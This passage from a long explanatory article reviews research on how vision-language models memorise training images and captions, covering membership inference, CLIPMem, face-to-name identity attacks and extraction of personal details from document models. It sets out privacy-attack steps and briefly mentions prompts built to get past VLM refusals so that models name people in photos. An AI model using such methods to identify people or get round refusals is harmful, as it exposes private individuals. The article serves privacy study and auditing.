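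where z is an image-text pair, $f_A$ is the target model and $f_B$ the reference. Take 1,000 training pairs. If the target model has the higher precision on 300, the reference model on 209, and they tie on the other 491, the gap is (300 − 209)/1,000, or 9.1%. Without memorisation the two models would be interchangeable, each would win about equally often, and the gap would be close to zero. The 209 pairs on which the reference model wins show how often one model beats the other by luck.

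The gap is more useful for comparing models than for estimating how many people's pictures a model has memorised. A gap of 9.1% does not mean that the model has memorised 9.1% of its training pairs. The formula ignores margins, so a lead of one object counts as much as a lead of twenty. A memorised pair also adds nothing to the gap if the target model would have done better on it even without memorising it. The population recall gap, a related measure, applies the same formula to recall.

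The researchers trained models on 1, 10 and 50 million pairs from the filtered LAION data, and on 1, 10 and 40 million from Shutterstock. The gaps shrank as the training sets grew, whichever public set they used for the search, though the size of the gaps depended on the public set. For the model trained on 10 million LAION pairs, the precision gap was 9.1% and the recall gap 9.2% when the public set was the photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. The reported standard deviations are at most 0.3 percentage points, but they come from resampling the tested pairs, so they don't include variation between training runs.

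These numbers are hard to apply to the models people use, for two reasons. First, the experiment's fifty million pairs are an eighth of what OpenAI collected for CLIP and less than 1% of LAION-5B. If the trend continues, the average gap is smaller in models trained on those larger datasets. Second, the researchers trained for 200 passes over the data, whereas the standard recipe for OpenCLIP, the open-source version of CLIP, uses 32. More passes increased memorisation, and stopping after 20 reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

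For someone whose photograph is in the training data, though, the average matters less than the extremes. Jayaraman and colleagues ranked the training pairs by how close the caption's vector was to the nearest public image, and had each model predict ten objects per picture. Among the ten highest-ranked pairs, the gap in precision was over 0.3, so the target model got at least three more objects right out of ten than the reference model. The gaps were larger when they ranked the pairs by how many objects the target model got right, but that ranking selects pairs on which the target happened to do well, so I would put more weight on the ranking by distance. On either ranking, a small minority of pairs is strongly memorised, even in a model with a modest average.

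Ordinary measures of quality don't reliably reveal memorisation. Meehan and colleagues found that memorisation in their image-only models could keep rising with further training while standard tests of the models' vectors showed no sign of overfitting.

### Masking the captions

Jayaraman and colleagues also used the test to see which changes to training reduce memorisation. Masking part of the text worked best. In ordinary CLIP training, the software crops each image differently on every pass, while the caption stays the same, so the model can fit itself closely to one exact wording. The researchers hid a random share of each caption's tokens during training, with these results for the model trained on 10 million LAION pairs:

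| Share of tokens masked | Population precision gap | Population recall gap | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 9.2% | 25.2% |
| 0.3 | 3.4% | 3.8% | 24.1% |

Accuracy here is how often the model, without further training, matches an ImageNet photograph to the name of the correct class. Masking 30% of the tokens removed more than three fifths of the precision gap and lowered accuracy by 1.1 percentage points. Masking half of them reduced the precision gap only slightly further, to 3.0%, and the recall gap to 1.9%, while lowering accuracy more. In a separate test of word order, masking improved the model's performance, probably because the model could no longer rely on recognising particular words.

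The gain may be smaller than it looks. The déjà vu test searches with the exact training caption, which a model trained on incomplete captions has seen less often. Part of the fall in measured memorisation may therefore come from a weaker response to the search query, with some of the information about the photograph still in the model. A test with reworded captions would help to distinguish this effect from a real loss of that information.

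### A text model as the reference

The two-model test is impractical for a model that has already been released, because there is usually no otherwise identical model trained on different data, and training one takes a lot of computing time. A single run on 40 million pairs took Kokhlikyan and colleagues about 10 days on 32 A100 processors. They therefore devised a one-model test, in which an existing text-embedding model called GTE replaces the reference model. GTE turns sentences into vectors, and sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors.

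For this test, the public photographs need captions. GTE finds the public captions most similar to the training caption and uses the objects in their photographs as its guess. If the training caption mentions a table full of fruit, GTE will find other captions about fruit, and their photographs will probably show apples and oranges. GTE has no access to the original picture, so its guess depends only on what usually accompanies such a caption. The model under study searches the same public set, and the researchers calculate the gap as before.

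A CLIP model trained on a stock photograph captioned "Flag of Saudi Arabia and travel accessories on a white background" recovered 29 of the photograph's 31 objects, while GTE, a text model, recovered one. The gap suggests strong memorisation, although GTE is a weaker stand-in than a second CLIP model that hadn't trained on the picture. For a photograph captioned "buddha bowl on wood background", a CLIP model that had never trained on the picture recovered 19 of the 20 objects, while GTE recovered only 2. The one-model test would count most of that difference as memorisation, though it comes from general knowledge of what buddha bowls look like.

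Using GTE could also cause the opposite error and hide real memorisation. For a photograph of colourful spices, GTE recovered 29 of 38 objects, while the reference CLIP model, which had not been trained on the photograph, recovered only 8. Kokhlikyan and colleagues chose these pictures to illustrate disagreement, so the pictures don't show how often the two models disagree. On average, the models' correct guesses overlapped by 84% when each used the 100 nearest public examples, but by only 59% with ten and 25% with one.

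The choice of settings therefore greatly affects the result. The table gives the population precision gap for all detected objects. "Own model" is the CLIP model the researchers trained on 40 million image-caption pairs from Shutterstock. "Open model" is a released CLIP model trained on YFCC15M, a subset of 15 million photographs from YFCC100M. The model under study can match the training caption to either public images or public captions.

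| Test | 1 neighbour | 10 neighbours | 100 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own model, two-model test | 0.030 | 0.060 | 0.054 |
| Own model, one-model test, images | 0.014 | 0.094 | 0.190 |
| Own model, one-model test, captions | 0.033 | 0.098 | 0.218 |
| Open model, one-model test, images | 0.140 | 0.156 | 0.257 |
| Open model, one-model test, captions | 0.053 | 0.054 | 0.066 |

With one neighbour and captions, the one-model test comes close to the two-model result for the researchers' own model. With 100 neighbours, it gives a gap three to four times as large.

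Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude in their abstract that open-source models typically memorise less than similar models trained on a subset of the data. Their image-only experiments support this, since released models trained on all of ImageNet had lower scores than models of the same types trained on 300,000 of its images. The CLIP results do not support it. In the main comparison, which matches captions to captions and has each model predict ten objects from ten neighbours, the open model and the researchers' own model both have a precision gap of about 0.07, and the researchers call the results comparable. When the models match captions to images, the open model has the larger gap, 0.143 against 0.081.

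In the table, too, the open model has the larger gap in every image column but the smaller gap in two of the three caption columns. The two models differ in architecture and in the kind of data they trained on, and the open model trained on fewer pairs, so even a consistent difference would be hard to explain. We can safely conclude only that the open CLIP model retains some details of its training pictures. It is still unknown whether released CLIP models generally memorise less than experimental ones.

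### CLIPMem

Wang and colleagues wanted a measure that needs neither an object detector nor a public set similar to the training data. CLIPMem works directly on the vectors. It starts from an alignment score, which follows the two things that contrastive training does: bring the true image and caption together, and push unrelated ones apart. For a model f, an image I and its caption T, the score is

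$$A(f, I, T) = \mathrm{sim}(I, T) - \operatorname{mean}_t\, \mathrm{sim}(I, t) - \operatorname{mean}_i\, \mathrm{sim}(i, T)$$

where sim is the cosine similarity between the model's vectors, and t and i are unrelated captions and images from a test set that neither model trained on. If training uses random variations of the images or captions, the first term is an average over such variations. CLIPMem is the difference between the score of a model f trained with the pair and that of a reference model g trained without it:

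$$\mathrm{CLIPMem}(I, T) = A(f, I, T) - A(g, I, T)$$

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Model | True pair | Image with unrelated captions | Caption with unrelated images | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f, trained with the pair | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| g, trained without it | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

CLIPMem is 0.28 − 0.10 = 0.18. The subtracted terms keep a general rise in similarities from being mistaken for memorisation. They overcorrect slightly, because a rise of 0.1 in every similarity is added once and subtracted twice, which lowers the score by 0.1.

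Wang and colleagues divide each raw difference by the range between the highest and lowest in the dataset, so the published scores lie between −1 and 1. If the raw differences ran from −0.10 to 0.30, the range would be 0.40 and the pair above would score 0.18/0.40, or 0.45. This makes it easy to compare pairs within one experiment. Comparisons between experiments are less reliable, because one extreme pair can widen the range and pull all the other scores towards zero.

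The researchers tested thousands of pairs at once to avoid training a new reference model for every pair. Most of their experiments used COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with five human-written captions each. Models f and g both trained on a large shared set, but f also trained on 5,000 candidate pairs and g on 5,000 others. The candidates had much higher scores than the shared pairs, and the pairs that only g had trained on had negative scores, as expected.

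CLIPMem can detect memorisation only in the candidates, because both models trained on the shared pairs. If both memorised those pairs, the two effects would cancel out. The low scores of the shared pairs therefore don't show that f did not memorise them, although Wang and colleagues interpret them that way. The shared pairs serve at most as a check on the method.

### Wrong and vague captions

The most memorised pairs often had vague or wrong captions. One was "A person is taken in this very picture" and another was "I am unable to see an image above", presumably from an annotator whose page failed to load. The least memorised pairs had clear subjects and exact captions, such as one describing a yellow and blue fire hydrant surrounded by leaves.

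To test whether the captions were the cause, the researchers shuffled the captions of 500 of the 5,000 candidates, so that each picture got another's caption, and trained again. The mis-captioned pairs averaged 0.586, against 0.440 for the other 4,500. In a model trained with the original captions, the candidates averaged 0.438, so the wrong captions barely affected the rest. This is the strongest result obtained with CLIPMem, because the researchers chose the pairs at random and changed only the captions. The 0.586 and 0.440 averages also come from the same model, which limits the problem with the scaling.

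The COCO models trained for 100 passes on about 70,000 pairs, whereas a web-scale model processes each picture only a few times. As a check, Wang and colleagues trained two more models on about 7 million YFCC100M pairs in a single pass, which gave the same total number of training examples. The average score was 0.425, slightly below the COCO models' 0.438. The most memorised pictures again had uninformative captions, including one that consisted of a name and an automatic phone signature. A model can therefore measurably memorise a picture after seeing it once. But the scores in each experiment have their own scale, so the similar averages do not prove that memorisation was equally strong.

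### The text encoder's share

Wang and colleagues also conclude that the text encoder contributes more to memorisation than the image encoder. They measured each separately with an older score for single encoders. The score takes two versions of one input, either two crops of an image or two captions of the same picture, and compares how close their vectors are in f and in g. If the vectors are closer in f, that suggests memorisation. The average score was 0.209 for the text encoder and 0.168 for the image encoder, but elsewhere the paper gives 0.209 as the figure for the image encoder, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The inputs also differ in kind, since captions by different people may vary more than crops of one photograph.

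Later work gives some independent support. *MultiMem* (Wang, Boenisch and colleagues, 2026) extended CLIPMem to models that also process sound or video. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on sound, images and text, and added random noise to the vectors of one kind of input at a time. Noise makes it harder for a model to fit a single example exactly. The overall memorisation score fell from 0.332 to 0.294 with noise on the text, 0.312 with noise on the images and 0.320 with noise on the sound. With more kinds of input, though, a bad caption was no longer the main cause of memorisation, and the most memorised examples were those whose sound, video and text had little to do with one another.

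If text is the larger source of memorisation, varying the captions should reduce memorisation, and it did in the CLIPMem experiments. The table shows the results for COCO. The researchers measured accuracy by training a simple classifier on the model's image vectors to recognise ImageNet classes.

| Change to training | CLIPMem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.438 | 63.1% |
| Five captions per image, used equally often | 0.423 | 64.9% |
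| Five generated images per caption | 0.424 | 64.6% |
| Five generated images and five captions | 0.417 | 64.8% |
| Moderate noise on text vectors (standard deviation 0.15) | 0.417 | 65.3% |
| Heavy noise on text vectors (standard deviation 1) | 0.504 | 51.9% |

These reductions are small, at most about 5% of the score, and varying the captions helped hardly more than varying the images. The gains in accuracy are also modest, given margins of error of about 0.8 to 1 percentage point. Still, moderate noise did not make the model worse, whereas reducing memorisation in models trained on labelled images usually does.

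Text masking, by contrast, had somewhat reduced accuracy in Jayaraman and colleagues' experiments. Wang and colleagues suggest this was because masked captions differ too much from real ones. Another possible reason is that the two groups measured accuracy differently. Jayaraman and colleagues tested masking with a task that uses both encoders, whereas the classifier in the CLIPMem experiments uses only the image vectors, so its accuracy would not reflect damage to the text encoder.

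Wang and colleagues also removed the most memorised pairs and retrained the model from scratch. On COCO, removing up to 100 of them raised accuracy sharply compared with removing random pairs, but somewhere between 400 and 800 removals, accuracy fell below that of random removal. They suggest that the first pairs removed were mostly badly captioned, while later ones were unusual but correct, and the model needed those to learn about rare things. When they repeated the experiment on labelled images with 200 labels deliberately switched, accuracy peaked after about 200 removals, which fits this explanation. A high memorisation score therefore isn't enough to justify removing a pair.

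### Scores without a reference model

Another approach needs much less computation because it uses only the similarity between an image and its caption. In *Practical Membership Inference Attacks Against Large-Scale Multi-Modal Models*, Ko, Jin and colleagues (2023) classified a pair as training data if its similarity was above a threshold. They tested this on OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-400M, which is eight times the size of the largest training set in the déjà vu experiments. The attack scored 0.75 to 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. But at a threshold that misclassified only 1% of the other pairs, it identified just 5% to 8% of the training pairs.

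They then trained a classifier on the models' vectors, using pairs known to be outside the training data and pairs with suspiciously high similarity. This raised the score to between 0.92 and 0.94, and the share caught at a 1% false alarm rate to between 72% and 76%. An attacker could collect the pairs known to be outside the training data from pages published after the model's release.

These results probably overstate how well the attack recognises training data, because the training pairs came from LAION and the comparison pairs from other datasets. LAION's pairs were filtered for similarity, so they would tend to score high even in a model that had never trained on them. The classifier may also have learned to tell one dataset from another. However, the filter can't fully explain the results, because the simple threshold still scored 0.67 to 0.70 for models trained on a dataset called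 CC12M, where the comparison pairs included some from LAION.

### What each measure misses

The measures need different things and have different blind spots:

| Measure | Needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two-model déjà vu test | Two trained models, the training pairs and public photographs | Covers only what the object detector can label |
| One-model déjà vu test | One model, some of its training pairs and public photographs with captions | May count general visual knowledge as memorisation |
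| CLIPMem | Two trained models, the training pairs and unrelated test pairs | Shows how strongly a pair is memorised, but not which details |
| Similarity threshold | One model and the pair in question | Cannot tell a memorised pair from an easy one |

None of these tests was designed for the most sensitive material in web datasets. If a photographed passport is in the training data, the déjà vu test might show that the model links the caption to a document on a table, but Detic doesn't read the name or number on it. Jayaraman and colleagues also blurred the faces in their LAION and ImageNet pictures, so their results don't measure how well a model retains someone's face. CLIPMem isn't limited to objects, but a high score for the passport could come from the background, the layout or the name. *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (2022) uses a more direct test, in which CLIP matches someone's photographs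 to a list of candidate names.

Results for single pictures are also less reliable than averages. In the image-only experiments of Kokhlikyan and colleagues, different reference models agreed on only about 40% of the examples that they could guess from correlation, even though they had trained on the same dataset. A picture may therefore look memorised when compared with one reference model but guessable when compared with another. Checking whether a model has memorised a particular person's photograph would require several reference models, which multiplies the computation needed.

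Nobody has published any of these measurements for a leading commercial model. The models in all these studies are small or openly available. In *MultiMem*, Wang and colleagues counted only two methods for measuring memorisation in image-text models, the déjà vu test and CLIPMem. The one-model test is the easiest to apply to a finished model, but it needs the model's vectors and pairs known to be in its training data. Companies that sell access to generative VLMs generally disclose neither. A developer could run CLIPMem internally by training a second model with a small set of pairs held back, but it would have to pay for a whole second training run.

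## Can private information be recovered from a trained model?

Private information can sometimes be recovered from a trained model. Researchers have obtained the names of thousands of public figures from CLIP models trained on web data, using only photographs of their faces. They have also obtained names, travel destinations and ticket numbers from models trained on a small collection of scanned documents, including details that appeared only once in the training data. Tests of whether a single web picture was in a model's training data are much less successful than early results suggested. Models can also infer private facts from a new photograph without having memorised anything about the person in it.

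### Matching a face to a known name

The Identity Inference Attack tests whether a CLIP model trained on captioned photographs of a particular person. Whoever runs it needs photographs of the person, the person's name and access to the model's similarity scores. *Does CLIP Know My Face?* sets out the steps:

1. Make a list of 1,000 candidate names that includes the real one.
2. Put each name into captions such as "a photo of" followed by the name. The researchers used 21 of these templates.
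3. For each photograph and template, find the name whose caption has the highest similarity to the photograph.
4. For each template, take the name that wins on the most photographs.
5. Conclude that the person was in the training data if the real name wins for at least one template.

A model that picked names at random would be right on one photograph in 1,000. The researchers multiply this chance for each further photograph, which gives two correct matches a probability of one in a million. That figure is too low, because photographs of the same person look alike and a model will tend to repeat its guess. A model can also rule out many names from a person's apparent sex and ethnicity. If 100 plausible names remain, the chance of a correct guess on one photograph rises to one in 100. The calculation therefore can't replace a test on people who were absent from the training data.

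The researchers ran this test on three OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-400M, using up to 30 photographs per person. They tested only actors, partly because the attack needs many photographs and partly because testing private individuals could violate their privacy. LAION's captions named all 507 actors for whom the researchers' main collection had enough photographs, so the researchers looked up 18 European actors whom they expected to be rarer, and found eight whose names did not appear. They compared these eight with 144 actors whose names occurred fewer than 300 times.

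The attack recognised more than 69% of the 144 and wrongly flagged none of the eight. Eight people are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. An attack that wrongly flagged 31% of absent people would still get all eight right about one time in 20.

A second experiment had better controls. The researchers took CC3M, a dataset of 2.8 million image-text pairs, and added captioned photographs of 100 actors while leaving out 100 others. They trained 18 models, covering three architectures and six different numbers of photographs per actor. With 75 photographs of each actor, the attack identified over 95% of the added actors and wrongly flagged fewer than 1.8% of the others. With ten photographs, it identified about two thirds of the added actors. With one photograph, it identified 24.9% in the only architecture for which the paper gives a figure.

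This experiment comes close to showing cause and effect, but CC3M's makers replaced people's names in the captions with words such as "actor", so the 100 added names were among the few in the dataset. A model might favour any name it has seen before, in which case it was choosing mainly among those 100 names instead of all 1,000. A useful control would be people whose names appear in the training captions but whose faces do not appear in the training images.

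This objection applies less to the LAION results, because LAION's captions contain many names. In the largest LAION model, the attack recognised about three in five of the actors who had only 25 to 50 captioned photographs among 400 million pairs. A model can therefore learn to recognise someone who makes up only a tiny part of its training data.

### Finding an unknown name

The Identity Inference Attack only confirms a name that the attacker already has. Webster and Furon (2025), in *Multi-modal Identity Extraction*, tried to find the name from photographs alone. They used VGGFace2, a collection of photographs of about 8,000 people, mainly public figures. The names of about 7,000 of these people occurred more than ten times in the captions of LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B. The other 1,000 were treated as absent from the training data, although some of their names may have occurred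 up to ten times.

They first repeated the Identity Inference Attack on this larger group. When they set the threshold so that the attack wrongly flagged 1% of the absent people, it recognised 45% to 55% of those present, depending on the model. With 0.25% wrongly flagged, it recognised only 14% to 21%. The attack works, but less reliably than the earlier result of no errors among eight people suggested.

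Webster and Furon assembled about a million candidates to find unknown names, mostly from the titles of English Wikipedia articles about living people. The attack finds the name most similar to each photograph, then counts how often each name comes first. It accepts the leading name only if it comes first much more often than the runner-up. If one name comes first for 60 photographs and the next for 10, the ratio is 6 and the attack will probably accept the leader, but if the counts are 60 and 50, the ratio is only 1.2. When the counts were this close, the competing names often shared a first name or surname.

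A stricter ratio gives fewer names but more correct ones. The table shows the share of people the attack named when 95% or 99.5% of its answers were right:

| Model and training data | Photographs held by the attacker | Named at 95% precision | Named at 99.5% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-G-14, LAION-2B | Several hundred per person | 47.4% | 32.5% |
| ViT-G-14, LAION-2B | 10 per person | 41.7% | 18.7% |
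| ViT-B-32, LAION-2B | Several hundred per person | 41.9% | 23.2% |
| ViT-B-32, LAION-2B | 10 per person | 34.2% | 3.0% |
| ViT-H-14, DataComp | Several hundred per person | 29.8% | 16.5% |
| ViT-H-14, DataComp | 10 per person | 25.3% | 5.1% |

Ten photographs work nearly as well as several hundred if the attacker can accept one wrong name in 20. At the strictest threshold, the attacker needs many more photographs, and results still vary widely. Another large model trained on LAION-2B named only 0.65% of people at 99.5% precision, even with all the photographs.

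A random guess would be right about once in a million times, and nothing in a face reveals a full name. A correct name is therefore good evidence that the model retained something about that person, even without a reference model to compare against. But the model may have learned the name from hundreds of captioned photographs, so the result does not show that it memorised any one of them. Some of the attacker's photographs may also have been in the training data, because both came from the web.

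The results for DataComp are surprising because its download script blurs faces. Webster and Furon altered the attacker's photographs to test what the models relied on. For one DataComp model, ViT-L-14, cropping the photographs tightly to the face reduced the share named at 95% precision from 36.3% to 2.1%, so the model depended heavily on hair or other surroundings. For a LAION model, the same crop reduced the share only from 44.8% to 25.9%. Blurring the faces in the photographs brought both shares close to zero, so the DataComp model depended on the face as well as its surroundings. It may have learned the faces from the many pictures that the blurring missed.

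The attack can also work without a list of names. Webster and Furon trained a language model to write captions that CLIP scored highly for 50 photographs of one person. The captions included the right name for 9% to 13% of the 4,000 people they tried. During this training the captions usually settled on the right profession, such as politics or sport, even when the name was wrong.

Generative VLMs did better from a single photograph. The researchers asked several of them for about ten possible names per person, using prompts designed to get around some providers' built-in refusals. GPT-4o's suggestions included the right name for about half of the people. Many of the other suggestions were invented, so the researchers used a CLIP model to choose among the names. At 95% precision, this method correctly named 22% of people. The result shows that a commercial model can retain links between faces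 and names even if it normally refuses to state them, though nobody outside OpenAI can tell which training data the links came from.

Both studies tested famous people. A private person with ten captioned photographs online might be as recognisable as an actor with ten, but the actor probably also appears in pictures whose captions the researchers did not match, and in a great deal of text. The CC3M experiment suggests that a single photograph is sometimes enough for recognition in a small dataset. Neither study has a comparable result for private individuals in a dataset with billions of image-text pairs.

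### Documents with the answer erased

In *Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models*, Pinto, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2024) studied models that answer questions about scanned pages, a form of visual question answering (VQA). They trained the models on DocVQA, a public collection of letters, forms, tickets and other industry documents with about 40,000 training questions. The answer to each question is written on the page. The researchers covered it with a blank box and asked the training question again. A model that still answered correctly had either memorised the answer or worked it out from the rest of the page.

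To tell these apart, they picked about 5,400 questions at random and inspected them by hand. They discarded those where part of the answer was still visible or could be worked out from the rest of the page, such as a total found by adding up a column, which left 4,654. They then trained a second model of each type without any of the selected questions. If only the first model could answer after the erasure, they counted the answer as memorised.

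By this measure, the best version of Donut, a model that reads documents directly from the image, had memorised 63 of the 4,654 answers (1.4%). These included personal details that occurred only once in the training data. Across the models, the details were mostly people's names, travel destinations and the serial numbers of tickets or products.

A single reference model can differ by chance, so the researchers checked the method with 50 training runs of two of the models. Each question was in the training data for 25 runs and absent from the other 25. If 20 of the 25 models trained on a question could answer it after the erasure, and one of the other 25 could, the memorisation score would be 20/25 − 1/25, or 0.76. Most questions scored zero because no model could answer them without seeing the answer. Questions that the simpler method had counted as memorised generally scored higher, and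 few models could answer them without having trained on them. This is stronger evidence than the face studies because it isolates the effect of individual training examples.

Donut memorised more answers as the researchers reduced the image resolution, with the number rising from 63 to 109, 168 and finally 756. If a model can't read the text on a page, it can reduce its training loss only by memorising the answer. PaLI-3, a model with 5 billion parameters that had first trained on web images and text, memorised much less. At its highest resolution, it gave no personal details that the reference model could not give. The researchers attribute this to PaLI-3's better general abilities, which reduce the need to memorise.

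An attacker would rarely have the original page with only the answer missing, so Pinto and colleagues tried less favourable conditions:

- With all text erased from the page, Donut's memorised answers fell from 63 to 26, and most of the personal details left were ones that had occurred more than six times.
- With the question reworded, the number fell considerably, but Donut and another model, Pix2Struct, still gave some details that had occurred only once.
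- With the right question and an unrelated page, Donut gave four memorised answers and Pix2Struct gave 21.
- With the right page and an unrelated question, no model gave a memorised answer.

The wording of the question was therefore more important than the exact image. An attacker who knows the layout of a driving licence and can guess the question "What is the address?" has some of what the attack requires. But these models were trained on question-and-answer pairs about such details, whereas a résumé in a web crawl normally comes with a caption or a file name, not a question about the applicant's address. The high rates for low-resolution images may not carry over to web-crawled data either, because they depend on training that rewards the model for stating text it can't read.

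### Why dates inflate membership tests

The document experiments recover a record's content, whereas membership inference tests only whether a model was trained on that record. The usual score is the probability that a test ranks a random training example above a random example from outside the training data, so 0.5 is chance. Published scores for VLMs look high, but many measure something other than membership.

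Researchers need examples that they know were not in the training data, often called non-members. For a model trained on undisclosed web data, the obvious choice is material published after the model's release, as Ko and colleagues suggested for CLIP. This material is correctly labelled as non-member, but pictures from different years differ in subject, camera and style. A test can therefore succeed by recognising new pictures, even if the model has memorised none of the old ones.

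The benchmark from *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) has this flaw because its training images come from COCO, whose photographs were on Flickr before 2014, while its non-members are recent Flickr photographs. In *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small image classifier on 300 of these pictures and tested it on another 300. It scored 0.991 without querying a VLM, while the best membership inference attack on LLaVA 1.5 scored 0.666 on the same benchmark. Counting the objects in each picture gave 0.82, because the older photographs had more wildlife, such as giraffes, and the newer ones had more man-made objects, such as ships.

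The benchmark's second part pairs training images with pictures that the image generator DALL-E made from the same captions. The subjects match, but the generated pictures have a different fine texture. A simple classifier that used only this texture scored 0.996.

These results show that the benchmark can be solved without membership information, but the attacks might still have used it. Zhu, Li and colleagues therefore rearranged the benchmark so membership could not help. In one version, every picture had been in the training data, but half came from COCO and half from LAION. An attack that detects only membership should score about 0.5. The best attack on LLaVA 1.5 scored 0.848. In another version, no picture had been in the training data, and the same attack scored 0.799. The attack was mostly detecting where the pictures came from.

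When the researchers instead drew both groups at random from COCO's own training and test images, no attack on four families of open VLMs scored above 0.57. They also trained classifiers on the models' internal vectors, which an outside attacker normally can't see, and most of these classifiers scored below 0.65. Model size, up to 72 billion parameters, made no clear difference.

Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result for web data in *OpenLVLM-MIA*. They built a LLaVA-style model entirely from public data, with a vision encoder trained on LAION-2B, so they knew which images it was trained on. For each of three training stages, they tested whether attacks could distinguish 1,000 training images from 1,000 similar images outside the training data. All the attacks scored between 0.407 and 0.527. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best attack identified 7.8% of the training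 images, slightly more than the 5% expected from guessing.

This is the most relevant membership test for a web-trained generative VLM, though it may understate the risk slightly. The researchers removed training images from the non-member set by matching exact file fingerprints, so resized copies may have remained. They also tested only attacks that use the model's output probabilities. An attack that used the original web captions or the model's parameters might do better.

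### When membership inference works

Attacks seem to work much better when the attacker has the exact training caption. Zhu, Li and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA 1.5, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small dataset. After three passes over the data, attacks that used the exact training text scored 0.75 to 0.79, while attacks without it were close to chance and reached only 0.61 to 0.65 even after ten passes. This may help explain why Ko and colleagues got better results on CLIP, since they compared each image with its original caption, though their results also benefited from differences between datasets. Someone who wants to check one of their own photographs can often get the caption from the web page, but a developer may have replaced it with a machine-written one before training.

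Attacks can also identify training images more reliably by testing them as a group. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models* (2025) suggests that the owner of a dataset could use all of it to test whether a model was trained on it without permission. Suppose an attack scores training images 0.3 standard deviations higher on average than other images. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a random training image will score higher than a random other image 58% of the time. Averaging the scores over groups of ten images multiplies the gap by √10, to 0.95 standard deviations, and the training group then scores higher 75% of the time. With groups of 30, it does so 88% of the time.

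However, averaging amplifies a difference in dates just as well as a difference in membership. *DistractMIA* (Tang, Zhu and Yang, 2026) reports a score of 0.916 for sets of ten images on the date-split Flickr benchmark. The attack adds an unrelated object to an image and measures how much the model's description changes, on the theory that it changes less if the model was trained on that image. The attack needs only the model's written answers, so it would suit commercial models. But the description could also change less for the kind of photograph that is common in COCO, and the Flickr benchmark can't separate that effect from memorisation.

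### A test that uses the model's gradients

The most recent of these methods, GradAudit, requires access to the model's parameters (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision–Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients*). It computes the gradient for each image-text pair, which is the direction in which training would change the parameters to reduce the loss on that pair. The researchers expect gradients to be more consistent across training examples than across other examples, because the model has already adjusted to the training examples.

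The method starts with some pairs known to be in the training data and some known to be outside it. It divides the gradients into slices, one for each row and column of the model's last few parameter matrices, and averages each slice over the known training pairs. It then measures how closely each known pair's gradient matches this average in each slice. It keeps a slice if the similarity is clearly higher for training pairs than for the others (say, 0.40 against 0.15) and drops it if the two are nearly equal (say, 0.22 against 0.21). A new pair's score is its average similarity over the remaining slices.

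| Model and data | Stage, as the researchers classify it | Score | Training pairs found at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, medical images | Pretraining | 0.665 | 23.8% |
| PubmedCLIP, radiology images | Pretraining | 0.810 | 26.3% |
| BLIP-ITM, COCO | Pretraining | 0.872 | 49.2% |
| LLaVA-Med, medical images | Pretraining | 0.661 | 13.5% |
| MiniGPT-v2, COCO | Pretraining | 0.637 | 21.5% |
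| Qwen2-VL, medical images | Fine-tuning | 0.801 | 14.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, fashion images | Fine-tuning | 0.927 | 66.8% |

GradAudit had the highest score in all seven tests, which suggests that gradients carry membership information that a model's outputs do not. For BiomedCLIP and LLaVA-Med, the non-members came from a different dataset, so those two results may include the same kind of error as the date-split benchmark. The other five tests used separate parts of one dataset, but their "pretraining" data were COCO or curated medical images, and models often train on COCO more than once. Gradients added little to the result for fashion images, since a simple test based on the loss scored 0.909.

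Zhu, Tang and colleagues also argue that GradAudit detects whether a model learned a particular image and caption together. In their test, it separated true training pairs from training images with shuffled captions, scoring 0.855. But a shuffled caption usually doesn't fit its image, and a model could detect that mismatch without having trained on either the image or the caption. The test therefore does not show that the model memorised the original pairing.

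The same objection applies to their estimate of how much material from Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, was in the training data of three models. They tested 810 captioned film frames and estimated that 88% had been in Qwen2-VL's training data and 91% in LLaVA-Med's. They had no frames that they knew to be outside the data, so they used mismatched images and captions for comparison. A frame may look like training data only because its caption is accurate, which makes the estimates too uncertain to support a copyright claim.

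### Guessing without memory

A model can recover some private information from a photograph even if it was never trained on a picture of the person. Road signs, shopfronts and vegetation can reveal where somebody is, and clothing or objects in a room may suggest a religion, an occupation or an illness.

In the original CLIP paper, Radford and colleagues tested whether the model could identify the country where a photograph was taken. The largest model chose from a list of 211 countries and was right about a third of the time, compared with less than 0.5% for random guessing. About 21.5% of the test photographs had duplicates in the training data. If the model had been recalling locations from these duplicates, it should have done much better on them. Its overall accuracy was only 0.2 percentage points higher than its accuracy on the photographs without duplicates, which implies a difference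 of about one point between the two groups. Nearly all of its success therefore came from general knowledge, although the training captions of the duplicates often did not mention the location, which probably limited what the model could memorise.

In the document study, Pinto and colleagues made a similar comparison, using a PaLI-3 reference model that had not trained on the selected questions. This model could fill in some erased answers from general knowledge of geography, chemistry or what an acronym usually means, so they excluded these answers from their count of memorised ones. They also cite earlier work in which language models inferred a person's gender or nationality from context. Names can also be partly guessable. Webster and Furon noticed that a model may choose the right name for someone because few others on the list fit the person's apparent ethnicity, which is one reason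 they used a long list.

Unlearning a training record would not stop this kind of inference. Suppose a model trained on a woman's photograph names her home city from it with probability 0.62. A model retrained without the photograph still does so with probability 0.60, because a distinctive tram is visible behind her. Unlearning aims to match the retrained model, so even perfect unlearning would reduce the probability only to 0.60. A photograph she takes after training has no training record to remove.

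A developer could try to remove a model's ability to infer where a photograph was taken, but that would make the model worse at recognising trams, street signs and buildings. The same knowledge helps tourists identify landmarks and journalists check where a picture was taken. Revealing the city of a person in a photograph does the same harm whether the model memorised the city or inferred it, but unlearning targets only the memorised information.

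### What the findings prove about web pretraining

The table ranks the findings by how much they establish about models trained on web crawls. A low rank does not mean an experiment was weak.

| Rank | Finding | What it establishes about web pretraining |
|---|---|---|
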